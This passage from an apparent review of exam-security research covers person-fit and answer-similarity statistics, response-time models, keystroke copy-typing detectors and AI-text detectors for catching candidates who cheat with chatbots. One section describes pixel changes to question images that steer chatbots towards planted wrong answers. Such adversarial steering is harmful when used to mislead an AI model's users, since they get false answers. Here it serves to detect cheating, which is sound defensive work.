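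The study tested items, so a test developer could use it to choose questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, without accusing anyone. It also offers some evidence about fairly recent models. If the six chatbots were equally represented, the three newer ones must have missed item 15 at least a quarter of the time, even if the older ones never got it right. But the newer models scored very high overall, and developers need to recheck their list of difficult items whenever a new model is released.

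The mismatch between human and machine difficulty also appears outside chemistry. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on about 1,050 questions in reading, history and economics. They correlated each model's confidence in the right answer with the share of people who answered correctly. The correlations were highest on one set of reading questions for English learners, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Most others were weaker, and on some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, the models were more confident on questions that children found harder.

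### Why the signal fades

A script with every answer right has no Guttman errors. The maximum possible number of errors, r(J − r), is also zero, so G* is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The Rasch model gives no finite ability estimate for a perfect script, so l_z can't be computed either. These statistics therefore can't distinguish a chatbot's perfect script from an excellent student's, and anyone who doubts such a script needs other evidence, such as response times.

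Perfect scripts become common well before a model is infallible. A model that gets each item right 98% of the time, independently, returns a perfect 22-item script on 64% of attempts. A single error doesn't make detection much easier. If it falls on the easiest item, G* is 1, its most extreme value, but a strong student whose only mistake is misreading that item gets the same value.

Models of mid-2026 are close to this point on school-level material. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) gave several of them 100 multiple-choice questions with images from each of three public collections. On school science, Claude Opus 4.8 got 91 right, Gemini 3.5 Flash 89 and GPT-5.6 Sol 94. On an expert-level collection covering many disciplines, the same models got 63 to 66. So a hard professional exam full of diagrams still gave examiners plenty of errors to find, though an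 ordinary school test gave far fewer.

Many students in a real class can also get perfect scores. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) analyses a Brown University economics course in which 86 students took a closed-book midterm at home. The average was 96 out of 100, and about 40 papers were perfect. A statistic based on right and wrong answers can't distinguish between those 40 papers.

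Help with only a few items is hard to detect for a different reason: honest answer patterns are irregular too. Take a 20-item test with four items at each of the five difficulties used above. An honest candidate with θ = 0.6 makes about 16 Guttman errors on average, with a standard deviation of about nine. If the candidate gets hidden help with three items at b = 1, just above their level, the expected score rises from 12 to nearly 14, which may be enough to pass. The expected number of errors rises only to 18, so this help is nearly undetectable from the pattern of answers. Help with three of the hardest items is easier to detect because it raises the expected number of errors to about 28, but that is still less than one and a half standard deviations above the honest average.

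Widespread cheating also makes detection harder, because it changes what counts as normal. Strugatski and Alexandron raised the share of chatbot scripts from 5% to 10% and then 25% by using fewer human scripts. At 10%, nearly all the differences between chatbots and students remained significant. At 25%, most of them disappeared, and ZU3 no longer separated any of the chatbots from the students on either test. The smaller sample can't be the main cause, because an AUROC of 0.9 would still have been highly significant with 20 chatbot scripts and 60 human ones.

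This happens because these indices rank items by difficulty using the answers of everyone tested, including the cheats. Suppose 80% of honest candidates get item A right and 60% get item B right, while a chatbot always misses A and always gets B. If 5% of scripts come from the chatbot, A still looks easier, with 76% correct against 62% for B. If 25% do, the figures are 60% and 70%, so B looks easier. An honest candidate who gets A right and misses B is then counted as making a Guttman error, while the chatbot's answers to the two items no longer count as one.

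A testing body can avoid this problem by estimating question difficulty from an earlier, supervised group. The baseline then stays the same however many people cheat later. This doesn't make it easier to detect cheating in perfect scripts, or by candidates who get help on only a few well-chosen questions.

### Matching a candidate's answers with a chatbot's

Answer similarity indices began as a way to catch a candidate who copies from a neighbour. They use the actual options chosen, which right-or-wrong scoring throws away. To know how surprising a match is, an index needs the chance that a candidate of a given ability picks each option. The nominal response model, an extension of IRT, supplies it:

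$$P_{iv}(\theta) = \frac{e^{\xi_{iv} + \lambda_{iv}\theta}}{\sum_h e^{\xi_{ih} + \lambda_{ih}\theta}}$$

This is the probability of choosing option v on item i. The parameter ξ reflects how popular the option is overall, and λ how its popularity changes with ability. Now hold the suspected source's answers fixed, and let π be the probability that the suspected copier, working alone, would pick the same option as the source on a given item. If M is the number of items on which the two agree, the omega index, which Wollack introduced in 1997, is

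$$\omega = \frac{M - \sum_i \pi_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \pi_i (1 - \pi_i)}}$$

Sunbul and Yormaz (2018), in *Investigating the Performance of Omega Index According to Item Parameters*, summarise the omega index (ω) as observed matches minus expected matches, divided by the standard error. On a long test with no copying, ω roughly follows a standard normal curve.

The generalized binomial test counts the same matches but computes their probability exactly. Van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006), in *Detecting Answer Copying When the Regular Response Process Follows a Known Response Model*, derived it. The chance of at least m matches on n items is

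$$P(M \geq m) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \; \sum_{|A|=k} \; \prod_{i \in A} \pi_i \prod_{i \notin A} (1 - \pi_i)$$

where A runs through every set of k items on which the two people could agree.

Counting matches has a good theoretical basis. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, compared the probability of M matches if the candidate copied some set of items with the probability if the candidate copied none. The ratio of the first to the second always rises with M, whichever items the candidate copied. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test based on the count therefore flags anyone whose count is above a threshold. The proof assumes that the match probabilities are known. It also considers only tests based on the count, so a test that also uses *which* answers match can do better.

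A matching answer is stronger evidence of copying when the candidate was unlikely to choose it independently. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of getting an item right, and a source gets it right too. A match is certain if the candidate copied and 90% likely if not, so it multiplies the odds of copying by only about 1.1. If the source instead chose a wrong option that the candidate would pick only 3% of the time, a match multiplies the odds by about 33, as much as 33 of the shared right answers combined. Van der Linden and Sotaridona, in *A statistical test for detecting answer copying on multiple-choice tests*, based an earlier test on matching wrong answers alone.

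A chatbot can replace the neighbour in these formulas. The testing body gives its questions to the leading models and treats each set of answers as a possible source. Omega suits this well because it takes the source's answers as given and doesn't require an ability estimate for the chatbot. Chatbot use also has an advantage over classroom copying for investigators, who can generate the source's answers at any time.

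It stops working as the models improve, however. Imagine a 40-item test with four options per item, and a candidate who submits a chatbot's answers unchanged. For simplicity, let all items be equally hard and all wrong options equally tempting. The candidate's estimated ability then comes entirely from the chatbot's score:

| Chatbot's score | Shared wrong answers | ω | Probability of 40 matches by chance |
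|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 40 | 12 | 7.3 | about 5 in 10¹⁷ |
| 38 of 40 | 2 | 2.9 | about 4 in 100,000 |
| 39 of 40 | 1 | 2.0 | about 3 in 1,000 |
| 40 of 40 | 0 | undefined | 1 |

In the second row, the 38 shared right answers would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the other two answers supply nearly all the evidence. This row also shows why the exact test is preferable, since a normal curve would give an ω of 2.9 a probability of about 2 in 1,000, which greatly understates the evidence. In the last row, the candidate's answers match those of everyone else with full marks, so there is no reason to pick the chatbot as the source.

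Among 1,000 honest candidates at the level in the third row, about three would match the chatbot completely, so a complete match is weaker evidence than it may look. The testing body would also have to compare answers with many sources, because a candidate may have used any version of any model, and the same model can answer differently on another run. Each extra comparison adds another chance of flagging an honest person. Romero and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple testing when looking for mass copying, which controls false alarms but makes a weak match even weaker as evidence.

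Simulations of ordinary copying had already suggested this. Topaz and Bahl report that, in Wollack's original study, omega achieved good power only when the candidate had copied at least 16 answers on an 80-item test (20%) or 12 on a 40-item test (30%). Sunbul and Yormaz simulated candidates who copied 20 answers on an 80-item test. Omega caught at least 93% of the copiers when those answers were to hard items that discriminated weakly between candidates, but in some conditions it caught none when the items were easy and discriminated sharply, especially if both copier and source had high ability. Sunbul and Yormaz also describe earlier simulations in which detection stayed below 50% unless the candidate copied 80% of the answers, if the source was more than two standard deviations above average, as a strong chatbot is.

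Omega does so well on hard items because a weak candidate is unlikely to get them right, which makes a match with a source who did surprising. But person-fit statistics already use the fact that a weak candidate got hard items right, without needing a match. A shared right answer can suggest that something is odd about the candidate, but it doesn't point to a chatbot rather than a textbook, a friend or a leaked answer key.

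In *Detecting suspicious persons in multiple-choice tests*, Uçar and Doğan (2026) combined the two approaches. They simulated 30-item tests, screened for unusual answer patterns, and then compared only the suspects with the people sitting next to them. On hard tests, screening with Kullback–Leibler divergence and then applying the generalized binomial test produced the fewest false positives, while using omega without screening produced the most. This two-step method makes sense for human copying, where a seating plan limits the possible sources. It suits chatbot help less well, because a seating plan can't identify a chatbot as the source and a screen for unusual patterns would miss a nearly perfect set of answers. The manual for CopyDetect, a software package that computes these indices, warns users not to treat them as sole evidence of copying.

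Open questions make similarity easier to detect, even between answers that earn full marks, because two correct solutions can take different routes. In the Brown midterm, many papers proved one result with the same convoluted argument by contradiction, although a short direct proof was standard. ChatGPT produced the same argument when the professor gave it his questions. However, π is unknown in this case, because nobody knows how often students working alone, perhaps after revising together, would have chosen that route.

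### Planting wrong answers

If detection depends on shared wrong answers and chatbots no longer give enough of them, an examiner can try to induce some. Braun and colleagues did this with questions that include an image. For each question, they picked a wrong option at random and made small changes to the image's pixels that pushed six open models towards that option, while leaving the question readable for people. They hoped the same image would also mislead commercial models whose workings they couldn't see.

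The altered image steered a commercial model to the planted option on only about 2% to 8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, depending on the collection. But images that worked tended to work every time, so the researchers could keep those questions and discard the rest. They asked each model each selected question 30 times. If a model gave the planted answer all 30 times, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was above 90%.

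From 300 candidate questions they assembled a 20-question test aimed at three models. For each candidate it gives the score

$$L = \sum_i \left[Y_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} + (1 - Y_i)\ln\frac{1 - p_i}{1 - q_i}\right]$$

A candidate copying the model chooses the planted option with probability p, and an honest student chooses it with probability q. Each planted option a candidate chooses multiplies the odds of copying by p/q, which is 18 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.05. Four such choices multiply the odds by more than 100,000. Multiplying these ratios gives rare choices more weight than a plain count of matches would.

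Braun and colleagues calculate that the test would catch at least 95% of students who copied all their answers from one of the three models, and would flag fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest students. No students took the test, so the false positive rate is based on five researchers' estimates of how often an honest student would choose each planted option. If they assume much more cautiously that half of honest students would choose each planted option, the rate rises to about 1 in 50.

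The test can also be less reliable for models it wasn't built for. It carried over fairly well to Gemini 3 Flash, but to catch 95% of students copying GPT-5.4, it would have to flag about 26% of honest ones. An update to a targeted model could likewise make the test less reliable after the examiner prepares it but before candidates sit it. Candidates can also avoid passing on the altered pixels by describing the image to the chatbot in words.

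## Detecting help from timing and typing

Person-fit and similarity statistics cannot detect help from a perfect answer sheet, but a computer-based test can also record how the candidate produced each answer. These records, called process data, include the time spent on each item, every key press and the path of the mouse. They can look odd even when the answers are perfect, because a candidate who already has an answer, or is copying one from another screen, skips the work that normally comes before it.

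### How long an answer should take

A raw response time means little without context. Twenty seconds is quick for a long calculation and slow for a definition, and some people work faster than others. Van der Linden (2006), in *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, separated the effect of the item from the effect of the person, and tried the model on an aptitude test for the US armed forces. If a candidate spends t seconds on an item, the model is

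$$\ln t = \beta - \tau + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,\, 1/\alpha^2)$$

Here β is the item's time intensity, meaning how much time it tends to take, and τ is the candidate's speed. The third parameter, α, is high when people of the same speed take similar times on the item. The model uses logarithms because response times can't fall below zero and usually include a long tail of slow answers. An item can have high time intensity and still be easy, such as adding up twenty small numbers.

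The standardised residual says how unusual a particular time is for that person on that item:

$$z = \alpha\left[\ln t - (\beta - \tau)\right]$$

On an item with β = 4 and α = 2, a candidate of average speed (τ = 0) typically takes e⁴, or about 55 seconds. If the candidate answers in 20 seconds, ln t is about 3, so z = 2 × (3 − 4) = −2. About 2% of honest answers would be that fast. For a slow candidate with τ = −0.5, the same 20 seconds gives z = −3, which happens about once in 750 honest answers. For a fast candidate with τ = 0.5, z is only −1.

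A single residual of −2 is not evidence of misconduct, since an honest candidate should produce about one on a 40-item test. Whether the answer is correct also matters. *Testing for aberrant behavior in response time modeling* (2014) describes a quick correct answer to a hard question as a possible sign of item preknowledge. Rapid guessing also produces very short times, but they occur in a run of items, often at the end of a test when time is running out, and most of the guesses will be wrong.

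### Finding leaked questions

To detect preknowledge, a testing body has to combine residuals over many items, but those residuals depend on the candidate's speed, τ, which it must estimate from the same response times. Suppose a candidate has seen half of a 40-item test and answers each of those items at z = −2 relative to their true speed. These fast answers raise the estimate of τ, so the residuals on the leaked items shrink to about −1 and those on the other items rise to about +1. In *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing*, van der Linden and Guo (2008) also used the candidate's right and wrong answers to estimate speed, and illustrated the method with data from the GMAT, a business-school admission test.

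Another solution is to compare the candidate's speed on the items that the testing body believes have leaked with their speed on the rest, as the three statistics in *Speed Difference Detection Based on Response Time Data* do. A general change in speed affects both sets equally and cancels out. If six of 40 items have leaked and the candidate answers those six at z = −2, the two averages differ by about 4.5 standard errors. An honest candidate would show a difference that large about three times in a million.

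This comparison only works if the list of leaked items is right. If only three of the six listed items leaked, and three other leaked items are in the comparison set, the difference drops to about 1.9 standard errors, which about 3% of honest candidates would reach. *Advancing test security*, a doctoral thesis, points out that most detection methods need the leaked items identified beforehand and do much worse when that list is wrong or incomplete. It proposes a model that simultaneously estimates which items leaked and who had seen them.

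Joint models like this have to assume what normal behaviour looks like. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) presents another model of answers and response times, which attributes every departure from its baseline to preknowledge. If the test measures two abilities instead of one, an honest candidate who is much better at one of them could look suspicious. In the paper's simulations, the model still worked despite several such errors in the baseline, but a testing body would still want to check its own data.

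Real preknowledge is hard to study because people who have it rarely say so. Toton and Maynes (2019), in *Detecting Examinees With Pre-knowledge in Experimental Data Using Conditional Scaling*, got around this by creating it. They randomly divided 93 undergraduates into three groups and gave them all a 25-item quantitative test. One group had no preview. The second group had 20 minutes to study 12 of the items, and the third got the same 12 items with the correct answers marked. The averages were:

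| | No preview | Saw questions | Saw questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per previewed item | 77 | 33 | 20 |
| Seconds per other item | 98 | 104 | 124 |
| Correct, of 12 previewed items | 7.7 | 8.6 | 11.3 |
| Correct, of 13 other items | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

Seeing the questions in advance without the answers more than halved the response time but added less than one correct answer. Response time can therefore reveal preknowledge that hardly affects the score. Students who also had the answers were faster still, by about two of the control group's standard deviations on the log scale.

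Toton and Maynes then compared each log time with the control group's times on the same item, using separate norms for right and wrong answers. A cluster analysis of the results separated students with and without preknowledge with 97% accuracy, and leaked from unleaked items with 96% accuracy. A testing body will probably do worse, because in this study the control students both set the norm and served as the honest cases, everyone else had seen the same half of the test minutes earlier, and nobody had a reason to hide it. A testing body also needs a comparison group it can trust, for which Toton and Maynes suggest pilot data or candidates from the first day of a new test form.

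In *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*, Qian, Staniewska and colleagues (2016) estimated normal response times from early candidates in two real licensing exams, then looked for unexpectedly fast correct answers from later candidates. In one exam, two of 111 items had possibly leaked, and two of 1,172 candidates showed signs of preknowledge on several items. They found nothing in the other exam, which chose each question according to the candidate's earlier answers. There may have been little preknowledge in either exam, but without confirmed cases, the researchers couldn't measure how much the method missed.

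### What AI help does to response times

A candidate who looks up answers with AI during the test hasn't seen the items before, so the pattern should be different. Getting a question to the model and reading the reply takes a certain time, and that time depends much less on how demanding the item is. Suppose the whole consultation takes 30 seconds for any item, and keep α = 2 and τ = 0:

| Time intensity β | Typical honest time | Time with help | z |
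|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | +0.8 |
| 4 | 55 seconds | 30 seconds | −1.2 |
| 5 | 148 seconds | 30 seconds | −3.2 |

Help slows the candidate down on quick items and speeds them up on long ones, so their average residual may be unremarkable even though their time no longer depends on the item. An honest candidate's log time rises by one for each unit of β, while the log time of the candidate in the table doesn't rise at all. On a 40-item test where β has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of this slope is about 0.16, so a slope near zero would be easy to see. A candidate who gives up quickly on long items would also have a flat slope, but would get most of those items wrong.

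The signal is much weaker if the candidate asks for help only occasionally. Help with five of the 40 items, spread evenly over short and long ones, lowers the expected slope from 1 to about 0.88, a drop of less than one standard error. Help is also harder to detect if it takes only a few seconds, because every answer is then quick and the candidate looks like someone who has seen the whole test or is fast and able. There are no unaffected items to compare with, unless the test includes some that the tool handles badly.

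The graph problems in the ALEKS study by Rismanchian and colleagues served that purpose. The study's 11.6% relative fall in response times is good evidence about a population of students but useless for judging an individual, because a fall of that size moves z by only about −0.25 when α is 2. The students who used AI must have sped up by more than the average, but nobody knows which students they were.

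Studies of individual exam records are small and lack confirmed cases. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams Through Behavior Analytics* (Akçapınar, 2025) analysed 52 first-year students who took a programming exam in a supervised computer laboratory. The exam had 25 multiple-choice questions, with a limit of 90 seconds each. The study counted how often each student selected text, right-clicked or moved away from the exam page, which are actions that some AI browser extensions require. It didn't analyse response times.

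A clustering algorithm sorted the students into six groups. The 34 students in the largest group did none of these things and averaged 41 points. Seventeen students, in four groups, either did all three or left the page often, and averaged about 72. The remaining student selected a lot of text but did nothing else suspicious, and scored 32. Akçapınar had noticed during the exam that some students select text as they read.

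AI help is a plausible explanation for the large gap of 30 points, but nobody confirmed that any of the 17 had used AI. A student who opened lecture notes would also have left the exam page, and 52 people is a small sample to divide into six groups. Akçapınar calls the study preliminary. It does suggest that an invigilator in the room may not be enough when students have an open browser, some of them on their own laptops.

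Response times are also harder to judge when a test gives different questions to different people. In *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, Fauss and Choi (2025) note that a typical time is hard to establish for an item that only a handful of candidates have answered. They suggest that trained models could predict normal times instead.

### Why copying looks different from composing

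Essays and other typed answers produce far more data than a multiple-choice click. A keystroke log records when each key goes down and comes up. Suppose a candidate presses A at 0 milliseconds, releases it at 90, presses B at 150 and releases it at 230. The dwell time of B, the time it stays down, is 80 milliseconds. The gap between releasing A and pressing B is 60 milliseconds. Software can also measure from press to press (150) or from release to release (140), and it can count pauses, deletions and cursor movements.

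People composing a text decide what to say, find the words, type them and judge the result. They tend to pause before a sentence or a word, then type a stretch quickly. They also delete phrases and go back to insert things. People transcribing a finished text read a few words, hold them in memory, type them and look back at the source. They type more steadily and make fewer changes, and more of their pauses fall in the middle or at the end of a word.

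These differences come from the task rather than the wording of the text, so a better chatbot doesn't directly remove them. This is an advantage over classifiers that judge the finished text. But keystrokes show at most that somebody was copying, not the source. A chatbot's essay, a friend's essay and an essay memorised from a coaching website may leave similar traces. An honest writer who plans each sentence before typing it may also look somewhat like someone copying.

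### Duolingo's copy-typing detector

The most informative results from a real high-stakes test come from the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home. One of its tasks gives candidates 30 seconds to read a question and five minutes to type a response. The software blocks pasting, so a candidate who wants to submit a chatbot's text has to type it out.

Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, trained a neural network to recognise this. They replaced the identity of each key with a label for whether the press entered a character, deleted something, moved the cursor or did something else, and they marked punctuation. The network therefore receives the rhythm of the typing, the length of the text and the position of the cursor, but not the words. Its first layers detect rhythms over a few keystrokes and condense the sequence to an eighth of its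 length. A Transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, then relates distant parts of the sequence to each other.

The data came from tests taken between January and August 2024. There were 12,000 samples of copy-typing and 126,000 honest ones. The researchers used 60% for training, 20% for tuning and the last 20% for the results below:

| Model | AUROC | Copy-typing caught at a 1% false positive rate |
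|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on summary features | 84.9% | 11.1% |
| Decision trees on summary features | 86.6% | 12.6% |
| Convolutional network only | 85.0% | 15.2% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 94.8% | 39.1% |
| Convolutional network with Transformer | 95.2% | 41.4% |

The summary features are counts and averages, such as the number of deletions and the typical pause. They miss most of what the best two models use, which is the order of events over a long stretch of typing. (An LSTM is an older kind of network for sequences.)

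Despite an AUROC of 95.2%, the best model catches only 41% of copy-typing at the stricter threshold. If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, as in the earlier example, it would catch about 51%. It catches less than that, so some honest typists must look very much like copyists.

If all 80 candidates with hidden help in the earlier group of 1,000 copy-typed, the detector would flag about 33 of them, along with nine honest candidates for the human proctors to clear. Copy-typing makes up about 9% of the study's data because of how the researchers assembled the samples, so that figure is not an estimate of how common copy-typing is.

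The labels affect both error rates. A session was labeled copy-typing if proctors had confirmed the use of outside material, with support from an AI detector and video, so the group contains cases that other methods had already caught. It leaves out candidates who hid their source from the camera or whose text didn't look machine-written, and the copy-typing detector may do worse on them.

Some of those candidates may even be in the honest group, which consisted of certified sessions where proctors found no violation and the test taker had no earlier ones. If 1% of the samples in this group were copied and the detector caught 41% of them, about two fifths of its apparent false positives would be correct detections. So the detector may catch less than 41.4% of copy-typing in general, and its false positive rate may be lower than 1%. The test samples also came from the same months as the training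 samples, so the results don't show how well the detector works as candidates change their methods.

At the same threshold, the false positive rate varied by region, from 0.2% for test takers in Northern America to 1.5% in Southern Asia and 2.8% in Eastern Asia. An honest candidate in Eastern Asia was about 12 times as likely to be flagged as one in Northern America, though Niu and colleagues describe the differences as small. Test takers from the two Asian regions made up 38% of the sample but received roughly three quarters of the false flags. Undetected copying, differences in keyboards, or differences in how people learn to write English could each account for part of this, and the published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

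### Why laboratory detectors look better

Laboratory studies often report accuracy near 99%. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on four collections of typing. On a University at Buffalo collection with 157 participants, a decision-tree detector reached an F1 of 98.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the positive predictive value and the true positive rate.

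Part of the difference from Duolingo's 41.4% comes from how the results were measured. In a laboratory set with equal numbers of copied and composed texts, a detector can use whichever threshold makes the fewest errors overall. Under the normal-curve assumption, a detector with Duolingo's AUROC would be right about 88% of the time in those conditions. The difference in measurement doesn't explain the remaining gap between 88% and 99%.

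All the Buffalo participants who copied text typed excerpts from the same speech, Steve Jobs's address to Stanford graduates. Mehta and colleagues' decision-tree detectors used average word length, the number of nouns per sentence and the timing of particular keys, as well as general rhythm, so they could have learned to recognise the speech rather than detect copying. In another of the four collections, from Stony Brook University, participants retyped texts they had written themselves, so the wording was a much weaker clue to copying. The same kind of detector had an F1 of about 86% on this collection.

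Labels in laboratory studies are also exact, because everyone in the copying condition copies everything openly, as the researcher asked. In a real test, a candidate may copy one paragraph and write the next, change words while copying, or type nervously because a camera is on. A proctor has to judge how to label the session.

Mehta and colleagues' two newer collections are closer to actual AI cheating. In the first, about 40 students answered questions themselves in one session and typed out ChatGPT's answers in another. In the second, 90 students wrote their own answers and later used a chatbot, with instructions to paraphrase its answers. The decision-tree detector had an F1 of 91% on copied text but 76% on paraphrased text. TypeNet, a neural network originally built to recognise people by their typing, reached 87% on paraphrased text. The session with AI always came second, so practice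 could explain some of the difference that the detectors picked up.

Results were much worse when the training and test data came from different collections. A decision-tree detector trained on the Stony Brook and Buffalo data got 95% of one class and 1% of the other wrong in the newer data, which means it gave nearly every text the same label. The paper's definitions conflict on whether that label was "honest" or "assisted". Its F1 was still 72%, but a detector that flags every text gets 67% when half the texts are assisted. A testing body would therefore have to validate a keystroke detector on its own task and candidates before relying on it.

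### Linking sessions by one helper

Typing can also help identify who was at the keyboard. Niu and colleagues describe organised services in which a human helper takes tests for many customers, using remote-control software or extra equipment that the webcam doesn't show. The customer sits in front of the camera and so passes the identity check. But if the same helper takes dozens of tests, the typing in those sessions should be similar.

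Their system measures how long each key stays down and how long the typist takes to move between particular pairs of keys. It also measures the direction and curvature of mouse movements just before a click, and the time between clicks. A neural network turns these measurements into a list of numbers for each session. The researchers trained it to produce similar lists for sessions by the same person and very different lists for sessions by different people. To stop it from relying on equipment or location, they trained it on pairs of different people who had the same type of keyboard or mouse, or lived in the same region.

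On 3,051 pairs of sessions by the same person and 3,051 pairs by different people, the system linked 89.3% of the same-person pairs at a 1% false positive rate. It linked 72.9% using keystrokes alone and 39.9% using the mouse alone. An older statistical method based on keystrokes linked 69.4%. False positive rates in the main regions were between about 0.4% and 1.1%, a much narrower range than for copy-typing.

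A 1% error rate per pair is still far too high for an automatic search. If the comparisons were independent, a session compared with 100 unrelated ones would have about a 63% chance of at least one false match. The data covered about 102,000 test takers, who form 5.2 billion pairs, so comparing them all at that rate would produce 52 million false links. Duolingo's design avoids this by retrieving the sessions most similar to one already under review, so a proctor can look for other connections, such as the same wording or the same room.

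The more serious limitation is that Niu and colleagues had too few confirmed cases from cheating rings, so they took their true pairs from repeat test-takers whose results Duolingo had certified. These people probably used the same computer each time. A paid helper may work through a remote connection that changes the timing, control a different customer's computer each time, and deliberately vary their behaviour. The 89.3% shows that people's typing and mouse movements are fairly stable from one test to another. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know how many sessions by professional helpers the system would link.

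Linking also does little to catch a candidate working alone with a chatbot. The candidate still does the typing, so the session matches only their own earlier sessions.

### When the help doesn't show in the typing

Copy-typing detectors work best when a candidate transcribes a finished text word for word. Paraphrasing weakens the signal because the candidate chooses some of the words, as in ordinary composition. If the candidate takes only an argument or an outline from the AI and writes the essay around it, the typing is real composition. Such help may matter little in a test of English writing, but in a test of reasoning the AI has supplied the most important part of the answer.

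Spoken help may also change the typing rhythm. A candidate who hears a sentence through an earpiece doesn't have to look back at a source and types at the speaker's pace. Niu and colleagues include live assistance among the possible sources of copy-typing, but they don't report results for it separately, so their 41.4% can't be taken as the detection rate for dictation.

Software that enters the text itself creates a different problem, because the log no longer records a person's typing. Crude automation may leave impossibly regular timing or text that appears without key presses. Better imitations are harder to rule out. In Mehta and colleagues' experiments, forged timings got past two of three detectors more than 90% of the time, though both caught the same forgeries after retraining on examples. A testing body that relies on keystrokes therefore also has to make sure that the candidate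 typed them on a physical keyboard, which the log alone can't establish.

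## Detecting AI-written and scripted responses

Even if a candidate fakes the typing record, examiners can still analyze the text. Testing bodies searched essays for copied passages long before chatbots, but this only works when there is a source to match. A chatbot can write a new essay for every candidate, so detectors have to look for more general differences between human and machine writing.

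### How text detectors work

The most common kind of detector is a classifier, a statistical model trained to separate texts known to be human-written from texts known to be AI-written. Some classifiers use features chosen in advance, such as the rate of grammatical errors. Others start from a pretrained language model and adjust it on the raw text. Hao (2026), of ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, writes in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that adjusted language models tend to be slightly more accurate but harder to explain, and can get much worse on new essay questions. Choi and Zu (2025), also at ETS, tested one such detector on deliberately altered texts in *Exploring the Interpretability of AI-Generated Response Detection with Probing* and found that it relied heavily on a narrow set of word cues. Such a detector could wrongly flag an honest candidate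 who often uses those words.

Another approach measures how predictable the text is. A reference language model goes through the text and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability, given the tokens before it. For N tokens w,

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{H}$$

H is the text's entropy. A perplexity of 20 means that the reference model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Chatbots tend to pick likely words, so their texts usually have lower perplexity than human-written ones.

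Human texts also differ in perplexity, so a threshold that suits one kind of writing may be useless for another. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured the entropy of Czech texts. Human texts from a corpus made up mostly of news and magazines averaged 3.30, and GPT-4o's imitations averaged 2.14. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between these averages would flag about 2% of the human texts. But thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34, and the same threshold would flag about 85% of them.

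A third method compares the response with texts that known models wrote for the same question. Hao describes GPTCollider, an ETS system for tests with a small, fixed set of essay questions. ETS can generate, say, 200 AI essays for each question and look for long overlaps with what candidates submit. This can work even if the candidate wrote half the essay, a case most classifiers handle poorly. Hao calls the results promising but gives no error rates.

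Asking a chatbot whether an essay is AI-written is less dependable. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) found that this was somewhat informative for programs and longer free-form writing, but unreliable for short answers and sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

### The advantage of knowing the question

A testing programme knows its questions, sets the time limit, and may hold thousands of essays written before ChatGPT. It can therefore train a detector on the kind of writing it has to judge, whereas a general detector must handle everything from poems to lab reports. The programme can also count how many of the old essays its detector wrongly flags.

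Zhong, Hao and colleagues at ETS tested AI detectors on GRE essays in *AI-generated Essays* (2024). They trained separate detectors for ten language models, using either perplexity or seven measures of language, such as grammar and word complexity. The perplexity detectors were 97.0% accurate for GPT-4o and 91.0% for Google's Gemini, while those using the language measures were 98.8% and 99.5% accurate. The figures imply that the Gemini perplexity detector missed 12% of the AI essays and flagged about 6% of the human ones, which is far too many for a real test.

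The language measures work partly because the AI essays contained fewer mistakes than the human ones. Having fewer mistakes can also raise an undetected AI essay's score. Hao (2026) reports in *AI-assisted Writing* that e-rater, ETS's automated scoring software, scored AI essays higher than human raters did.

The best general detectors have also improved, at least on long, unaltered texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector, on 20,100 web pages from a control period in which AI text should have been almost absent, and the detector flagged only two. The trade-off for so few false positives is that Pangram 4 misses some AI text. It caught only 71% of a collection of AI text in languages other than English. A testing programme may still be better off buying a detector like this than building one, but it needs to check the error rates on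 its own essays.

Short answers remain hard for any detector, because each word adds only a little evidence. Suppose the scores of human and AI texts form normal curves whose centres are four standard deviations apart at 400 words, and that each word contributes independently. The gap then shrinks with the square root of the length:

| Length | Gap in standard deviations | AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
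|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 4 | 95% |
| 100 words | 2 | 37% |
| 25 words | 1 | 9% |

In *Detecting LLM-Generated Short Answers and Effects on Learner Performance*, Bhushan and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model for learners' short responses. It reached 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for GPTZero, a commercial detector. Human coders labeled the answers by judging which ones looked AI-written, so both figures measure agreement with people who may have been wrong.

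### When candidates use a different model

A programme can't know which model a candidate will use, and the model may be newer than the detector. Hao's 2026 study tested how much this matters. Hao used each of seven OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, to generate 200 essays on each of two published GRE questions, and added human essays on the same questions. Hao then trained a detector for each model on 300 of its essays and 100 human ones. The test set for each model contained its remaining 100 essays and 100 human essays that hadn't been used to train any detector.

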